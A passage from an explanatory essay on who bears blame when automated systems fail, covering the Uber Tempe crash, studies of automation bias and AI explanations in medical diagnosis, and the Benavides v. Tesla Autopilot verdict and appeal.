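Elish's main examples predate self-driving cars. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators shut off pumps they should have left running. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall amid confusing alarms. Early news coverage of both accidents focused on human error. She does not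 claim that every operator is blamed in this way. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer.

The days after the Tempe crash followed the pattern Elish describes. Television stations replayed the footage of Vasquez looking down, and the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against her. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's term to Vasquez and warns that the same thing could happen to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and misses a dangerous recommendation.

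But Vasquez fits the definition less well than the Air France pilots do. The pilots were looking at their instruments and could not make sense of them. Vasquez had limited control over the software, but she had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and a simple instruction to watch where the car was going. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* doubts that she had enough support to properly bear moral responsibility for the crash. That seems too generous, because she was still able to do what the job required. Better support would have made her failure less likely, and its absence may reduce her blame. Porter and colleagues, who are sympathetic to operators in general, accept that she was negligent.

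The prosecutor's argument is also incomplete, because the fact that Vasquez had one job is not evidence that Uber met its own responsibilities. They can both be at fault, Vasquez for not looking and Uber for building a test programme in which one person's not looking was enough to kill someone. The idea of a crumple zone is most convincing as an explanation of why the most visible failure went to court and the others did not, and accepting that explanation does not require believing that Vasquez was innocent.

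Elish also expects the blame to leave the technology looking faultless, but the investigation criticised the software at length and Uber changed it. The company also put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds, and set up a safety department. Arizona fits her account better. The NTSB noted in November 2019 that the state had not changed its requirements since the crash, so another company could still test a car there with one operator on board and without submitting a safety plan.

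## Whether explanations help doctors catch an AI's errors

Unlike the Uber operator in Tempe, who was looking away when her car failed, a doctor who uses a diagnostic AI is usually looking at both the case and the AI's output, and has to decide whether to accept that output. Many plans for safe medical AI rely on this doctor to notice mistakes. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A doctor who sees that an output was based on a bad reason should then reject it.

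Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, could keep doctors from catching an AI's errors. Unlike a complacent supervisor, who stops checking, a doctor with automation bias may study the case carefully and still agree with a wrong output.

### A randomised test with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's errors in a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states an online survey with nine vignettes. Each vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure, meaning that the lungs could not get enough oxygen into the blood, and included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians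 judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

The clinicians worked through the first two vignettes without AI, to measure how well they did alone. The next six vignettes included an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. Three used a standard model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and three used models they had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over, and another overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity. In the last vignette, a hypothetical colleague gave correct advice.

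The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the scores alone and 226 to see explanations as well, in the form of heat maps laid over the X-ray. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* (2023) adds that a heat map appeared only when a score reached 50. The standard model's maps highlighted relevant areas of the lung, while the age-biased model's maps highlighted the bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

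| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Baseline |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The baseline's interval ran from 68.3 to 77.8 per cent.

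Each clinician made nine assessments with the biased models, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. They may therefore have had no effect, made the loss slightly worse or recovered up to about two thirds of it. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done better without the biased models.

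Most of the drop in accuracy was in specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out, which means they more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. Live Science reports that they chose the correct treatment 70.3 per cent of the time without AI and 55.1 per cent with the biased models, whether or not they saw explanations.

Answering an online survey is very different from working on a ward, and the participants did not include radiologists, who might have been quicker to question a heat map over the spine. But the clinicians who took part do work that would require them to act on such a score. They may also have been unusually easy to mislead, since AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* (2023) reports that two thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased against or towards particular groups of patients.

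### Mammogram readers and a simulated AI

An AI's errors can mislead specialists too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images and helping doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

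| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right (± standard deviation) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% ± 11.7 | 19.8% ± 14.0 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% ± 10.1 | 24.8% ± 11.6 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% ± 4.2 | 45.5% ± 9.1 |

The standard deviation shows how much individual readers differed. When a wrong suggestion was too high on the scale, inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow it.

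At these rates, an inexperienced reader would get about 25 of the 40 test mammograms right (28 × 0.797 + 12 × 0.198 = 24.7), and a very experienced reader would get about 28.5. Copying every AI suggestion would have produced 28 correct answers, so only the very experienced readers would do at least as well as copying.

The drop on each misleading case matters more than these totals, because a real product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably not sell. But that drop is hard to interpret. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with the same radiologists' performance without AI, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of explanations, because all the readers used the same interface. It included a heat map that could be turned off, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist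 Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings normal without its help but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 normal both times. Experience does not always protect readers when the AI instead misses a disease. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists typically found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI had missed them. They also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had missed.

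### What later research found about explanations

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two, though this count ignores the size of each effect. In three of the studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

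Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found a gap between clinicians' opinions of explanations and how much the explanations help them. Of 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Explanations improved safety in two, reduced it in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time even though the researchers had deliberately included its mistakes.

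One of the better studies in that review involved 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant and amounted to one more correctly graded scan for every five surgeons. The heat maps changed some surgeons' minds, but 31 per cent of those changes were wrong.

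Most of this research concerns images. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses with brief rationales. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the consultations were randomly assigned by computer to be with or without the assistant. After statistical adjustment, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one 62.3 per cent of the time without the assistant and 74.6 per cent with it, a gain of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

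When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and doctors could see it, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations. When the assistant ran in the background and doctors could not see its wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47. Much of the agreement therefore came from hard cases that both the doctors and the assistant got wrong. The remaining difference could reflect automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

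The study's results are encouraging for AI assistance, but it did not test whether the rationales contributed to them. The cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by the time the results appeared. A current system might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would not necessarily be easier to spot.

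### Why a heat map can fail to expose an error

To catch the age-biased model's errors, a clinician had to look at the heat map, understand that the colours showed what had influenced the score, and realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. They then had to disregard the wrong score and make the diagnosis themselves. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who did all this would still only have been diagnosing unaided, and unaided clinicians in this study were right 73 per cent of the time.

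Real errors are often subtler than one in which the heat map highlights the spine. A model can respond to the correct part of the lung and still misclassify what is there. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* warns that the main contributors to a model's correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. When they do, the heat maps for correct and incorrect predictions look much alike, and a doctor who sees the right area highlighted may feel reassured about a wrong prediction.

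Heat maps are also poorly suited to catching diseases the AI has missed. In Jabbour's study no map appeared below a score of 50, so a clinician would have had no explanation to check if the model had overlooked a case of pneumonia. Highlighting can even make doctors more likely to miss disease elsewhere in an image, because it draws the eye. *The message matters*, a study of computer-aided cancer detection, cites earlier experiments in which people reading the images missed more cancers outside the highlighted area than they did with no aid. It calls this an over-reliance effect.

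Doctors may not examine an AI's explanation more closely when its recommendation is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. An AI gave them recommendations, some of which were unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors paid no more attention to explanations for unsafe recommendations than to those for safe ones.

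### Explanations and workflows that helped

The two studies in which Ud Din and colleagues found a safety benefit both used formats that make it harder to accept an answer passively. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, a format its designers called "judicial". These formats seem more promising than a heat map because they give a doctor something to compare with the patient, but 26 people are too few to be sure. The largest experiment on example-based explanations had 118 participants, who preferred altered images showing what would have changed the model's output. But they were not medical experts, and their preference doesn't show that the images would help anyone catch errors.

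*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only correct AI advice, so an explanation that made people accept everything would also have improved accuracy.

Explanations have a better record of helping people find errors when they examine a model before it is used on patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death, so its predictions could go wrong if a hospital changed its visiting arrangements. A reviewer can look for such patterns across thousands of records while no patient is waiting for a decision.

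Redesigning the whole workflow can also produce good results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two readers check each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. The trial shows that doctors and AI can work well together on a well-defined task, but it compared two ways of organising screening and did not test explanations.

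### When doctors reject good advice

A supervisor can also fail by rejecting correct outputs. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer on a sliding scale and could then revise their own. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right in 19 of the 24 cases and told participants that it was about 80 per cent accurate. The AI gave no explanation beyond its position on the scale.

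Dermatologists switched to the correct answer only 10 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their correct answer 86 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

A simple formula puts both kinds of failure together. Suppose an AI produces n outputs and gets a share e of them wrong. The supervisor catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share o of the correct outputs. The number of errors that remain is

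E = n[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o]

The first term is the number of AI errors that the supervisor lets through, and the second is the number of new errors that the supervisor adds. If an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 5 per cent are wrong, a supervisor who catches 40 per cent of the errors and overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs lets 30 errors through and adds 19. The total is 49 errors, compared with 50 without supervision.

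The counts published by Küper and colleagues allow the same calculation with real doctors.

| | Illustration | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 5% | 20.8% |
| Share of AI errors caught (c) | 40% | 43.9% |
| Share of correct outputs overridden (o) | 2% | 29.5% |
| Errors per 1,000 from the AI alone | 50 | 208 |
| Errors per 1,000 after supervision | 49 | 351 |

Across 5,352 decisions, the dermatologists' final answers contained 1,876 errors, compared with 1,115 in the AI's own answers. These figures somewhat understate the doctors' ability, because the researchers counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, and a dermatologist in a clinic can ask about a lesion's history or examine it more closely. The researchers also fixed the AI's accuracy in advance, so the result is no evidence that a real model would beat dermatologists. It does show that a supervisor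 can catch a respectable share of an AI's errors and still increase the total.

The formula gives every error the same weight, but some medical errors are more serious than others. In the illustration, the supervision would be well worth having if the 20 errors caught were missed cancers and the 19 added were unnecessary follow-up scans, but harmful if the reverse were true.

Supervision reduces the total number of errors only if o is less than ec / (1 − e). In the illustration that limit is about 2.1 per cent, so the supervisor reduces errors only slightly. If the maker improves the AI until it is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the supervisor works as before, supervision leaves about 26 errors in 1,000, compared with 10 from the AI alone. A doctor who reduces errors with a mediocre model can therefore add errors with a good one, unless they learn to override it less often or more accurately.

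The formula also helps account for the mixed results on explanations. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive reduces both o and c. If it halved both in the original illustration, 49.5 errors would remain, almost exactly as many as before. An explanation is useful only if it helps the doctor tell the AI's errors from its correct outputs.

### What else a supervisor needs

Independent evidence is the most direct way to tell an AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. The Spanish doctors often made the same mistake as an AI assistant whose suggestions they could not see, probably because both were working from the same conversation. A blood test or an earlier scan could reveal such a mistake where a rationale drawn from that conversation could not. Doctors also need to keep the skill to judge that evidence. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found precancerous growths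 in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before it became routine, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without it afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's output might protect their independence, but the evidence is unclear. The dermatologists in Küper's study committed first and then ignored most of the good advice. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, doctors did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

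Checking an AI's output takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the average time for reading a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI. The readers raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer cancers, and sensitivity fell by 7 per cent. The Swedish trial shows that faster reading need not be worse, but a hospital should measure whether more disease is missed before it counts the time saved as a benefit. According to AuntMinnie, an editorial accompanying Jabbour's study warned that time pressure on clinicians would probably compound errors from automation bias.

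Many of Jabbour's participants did not know about AI bias, so training might help, but general lessons may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Michael Sjoding, a senior author of Jabbour's study, told Live Science that there was still optimism about more specific training. Teaching doctors where their own hospital's model tends to fail might work better, but the hospital would first have to identify those failures.

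Doctors need feedback to learn when to distrust a model. A radiologist who accepts a mistaken "all clear" may never hear what happened to the patient, and so has no reason to trust the model less next time. None of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance, which is a serious gap in the research. A hospital could provide this feedback by comparing the AI's output and the doctor's decision with the eventual diagnosis, then telling doctors when they accepted an AI error and when they wrongly overrode the AI.

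Finally, the doctor needs authority to overrule the system. The participants in these experiments could reject the AI's output without justifying the decision to a manager or falling behind on a list of patients. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. It might, but holding doctors accountable without giving them the means to check the output would create the kind of unachievable duty that Porter and colleagues warn about.

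Individual doctors cannot notice some errors, or lack the authority to correct them. A doctor who sees three patients over 80 in a week cannot easily tell that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in that age group, but the hospital can check hundreds of cases and withdraw the model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, recommends asking whether the vendor, the institution or the clinician is accountable when a tool fails, and ideally getting the answer before the tool is used.

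## How real and mock juries divide blame between user and maker

A court may have to decide who is responsible for a tool's failure if nobody has settled that in advance. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a death between a driver who was not watching the road and the company whose software was helping him drive. Tesla had to defend its design before a jury that could order it to pay damages, whereas Uber never had to defend its test programme at trial.

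### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver assistance system that adjusts the car's speed to the car ahead and keeps it in its lane. The driver still has to watch the road. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

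The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists what the car and the driver, McGee, each did. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he did this. Autosteer kept steering, and the car detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert.

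McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. At 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, he would have had 11 seconds before reaching it. The victims' lawyers said the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres), nearly 4 seconds away. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber used in Tempe, needs about 55 metres to stop (27.7² / (2 × 7)), ignoring any delay.

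So there was probably room to stop, but Tesla had designed its emergency braking to respond only to objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was off the road. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the braking. As in Tempe, explaining how the software classified objects would have settled little, because the car had detected the Tahoe and the dispute was about what Tesla should have made it do next.

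### What Tesla knew and what McGee believed

Tesla warned in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. But the software let drivers turn it on anywhere it could follow a lane, including two-lane country roads like the one McGee was on. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect when a driver stops paying attention. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

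Autopilot judged attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, which shows at most that a hand is there. Some owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On the day of the crash, he had already had one and was one warning away from another strikeout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but Tesla neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

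Tesla's publicity had also made Autopilot sound much more capable than the manual did. In a commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of the commercial were staged, and a car crashed during filming. Two days before McGee's crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

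It is less clear that any of this affected McGee. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car, but also that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to respond to a stop sign. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, thought he had dropped his phone and assumed the car would cope. She conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

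The evidence about the strikeouts seems more damaging to Tesla, because it does not depend on what McGee had watched. One of the victims' experts accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds before it happened. But over the previous three months, Tesla had a record of his behaviour and could have locked him out of Autopilot for longer.

### The missing crash data

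The victims' lawyers had trouble finding out what the car had detected. After a serious crash, a Tesla bundles the data from its sensors and software into a file and sends it to the company, which can turn it into a video of what the system detected and did. The lawyers began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

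In August 2024, the victims' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole file and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The victims accused the company of hiding the data and trying to destroy it, and asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial.

Judge Beth Bloom refused. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), she found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She ordered Tesla to pay what the victims had spent recovering and analysing the file. The victims had the data three months before the trial, so the delay did not damage their case.

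Whatever the reason for the delay, the best explanation of the crash stayed on the maker's servers for more than five years. The victims got it because they had a court that could order disclosure, their own experts and a second copy held by the police, a combination that few people harmed by software will have.

### How the jury reached 243 million dollars

Before the trial, Judge Bloom dismissed two of the victims' four claims. The misrepresentation claim failed because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. The other claim was for a manufacturing defect, which in Florida means that a particular item differs from its intended design. The victims argued that the court should keep this claim open because nobody had yet worked out how to classify mistakes in developing AI software. Bloom replied that they still needed evidence that McGee's car differed from its design,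 and that they had none.

That left defective design and failure to warn. Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. They ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The jury must judge the product by the technology of its time, in this case 2019. The victims named three things the car lacked:

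- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, known as geofencing
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. This time the victims were bystanders, who had not bought the car or agreed to any warnings. According to The Spokesman-Review, the jury deliberated for less than a day and found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum.

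The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million. Tesla owes 33 per cent of each amount, plus punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant and deter others.

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
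| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages therefore make up more than four fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that the company expects to pay far less than the verdict even if it loses its appeal, because of a pretrial agreement between the two sides.

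### Tesla's appeal

In a motion filed four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that the victims' lawyers had inflamed the jury with evidence about Musk, the missing data and other Autopilot crashes. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. Insurance Journal quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

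Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, where business groups have backed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that, in hindsight, jurors may see the lack of a feature that was new in 2019 as an obvious omission because they have since got used to having it. The Chamber also points out that the victims did not claim every car needs geofencing and a driver camera, only a car with something like Autopilot. Tesla might therefore have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance, which would be a bad incentive if such systems save lives.

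This is a serious argument, but it depends on treating Autopilot as a safety feature that failed to prevent one more accident. The victims argued that Autopilot also created a danger by encouraging drivers to stop paying attention. The federal road safety regulator later reached a similar view in an investigation that led to a recall in December 2023. It found that Autopilot made drivers confident while doing too little to keep them engaged. That finding came too late to show what Tesla knew in 2019, but the NTSB's recommendations came early enough to do so.

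Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. The victims' experts conceded that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. A longer lockout after a strikeout might have made him more careful, as Cummings argued, but no one can be sure. The jury's decision to assign McGee two thirds of the responsibility seems reasonable given that evidence, although the percentages look more exact than any such judgement can be.

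The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida law allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car design cases the carmaker must have shown a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider them because Tesla had ignored the NTSB's warning despite evidence that it could have geofenced Autopilot. But in February 2025 a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers and complied with industry standards.

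The amount of punitive damages is also in dispute. Florida generally caps them at three times compensation, and Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would calculate it from Tesla's share alone, $42.57 million, which allows up to $127.71 million. The Chamber gives the example of a defendant who is 1 per cent responsible for $1 million of harm. Under Bloom's method, that defendant would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to its share of the compensation.

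| If the appeals court | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| upholds the whole verdict | $242.57 million |
| caps the punishment at three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| limits the punishment to Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| removes the punishment | $42.57 million |
| finds Tesla not liable | nothing |

These figures keep the compensation the jury set, which Tesla also wants reduced. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on Tesla's side in July 2026. It also describes a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems but died in committee in March. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

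### Paying for harm without being to blame

The award comb ​ines compensation, which settles who should bear the cost of an injury, with punitive damages, which punish conduct bad enough to deserve it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, notes that the victims went to trial only on strict-liability claims. To win compensation, they had to prove that the car was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm, but not that anyone at Tesla had been careless. To win punitive damages, they needed clear and convincing evidence of grave fault.

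The foundation uses this contrast to argue against the punitive award, but it is also relevant to Matthias's responsibility gap. When nobody deserves blame for a machine's error, it can still be fair to make the company that sold the machine pay. The company can spread the cost across its customers and is better placed than a bystander to make the next version safer.

The best argument for punitive damages is that a company can treat compensation alone as a cost of doing business. If Tesla saved more by leaving Autopilot unrestricted than it expected to pay victims, $43 million in compensation would give it little reason to change. This argument does not show that $200 million was the right amount, or that Tesla's conduct met Florida's very high standard for punitive damages.

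### Mock jurors and the radiologist who missed a bleed

A real verdict does not show which facts persuaded the jury, but researchers can study this by giving different people the same case with one fact changed. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist sued by a patient over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case.

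| What the participant read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, with its error rate | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but looked much worse when the AI had found the disease. When the AI made the same mistake, this did little to reduce the blame on the radiologist. The differences between that version and the one without AI are small enough to be due to chance, with only about 133 people in each group.

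Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When the AI had found the disease, participants learned how often its alarms were false, which reduced support for the patient by 24 percentage points in the brain bleed case. When the AI had missed the disease, they learned how often it was wrong about scans it marked as clear, which reduced support by 16 points in the same case. The reductions in the cancer case were 6 and 7 points, which could be due to chance.

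Unlike a heat map, an error rate doesn't help explain why the AI flagged this scan, but it helps jurors judge how much a careful doctor should have relied on the alarm. If most alarms are false, a doctor who dismisses one may be acting sensibly, even if that alarm turns out to be right. Jurors who aren't given the error rate see only the alarm at issue in the case.

This could also lead doctors to defer to AI. A radiologist who expects to be sued for overruling a correct AI, but gets no credit for overruling a wrong one, has a reason to go along with it, and more of the AI's errors would then get through. Hospitals that want their doctors to judge independently should therefore keep good records of how often their AI is wrong, partly so that a court can see them.

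Bernstein and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the order of a radiologist's work affected the verdicts of 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About three quarters of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. Just over half did so when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

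Jurors seem to treat the first reading as a sign of care. But the evidence is mixed on whether doctors make better decisions when they commit to a diagnosis first, so the workflow that looks best in court may not catch the most disease. Reading every scan twice also takes time, and the hospital usually decides whether radiologists have that time.

Participants in both studies judged only the radiologist. They could not assign any responsibility to the software company or the hospital, whereas the Miami jury assigned a third to the maker. The results therefore show what makes a user seem more or less negligent, but not how people would divide blame among several parties.

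Awad, Levine and colleagues did offer that choice in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), an experiment about crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants mostly blamed that one. When both had, they blamed the machine less. The Miami verdict fits this pattern, since the jury assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla, though he had also admitted to running a stop sign while looking for his phone.

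### Whether explanations shift the blame

None of these experiments gave people an explanation of the AI's output. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued that explanations could make it harder to hold the right people responsible.

A system that gives reasons for its decisions seems more like a person. People may then blame the system itself, which takes attention away from the company that developed it. A post-hoc explanation is especially misleading here, because the model didn't use those reasons to make the decision.

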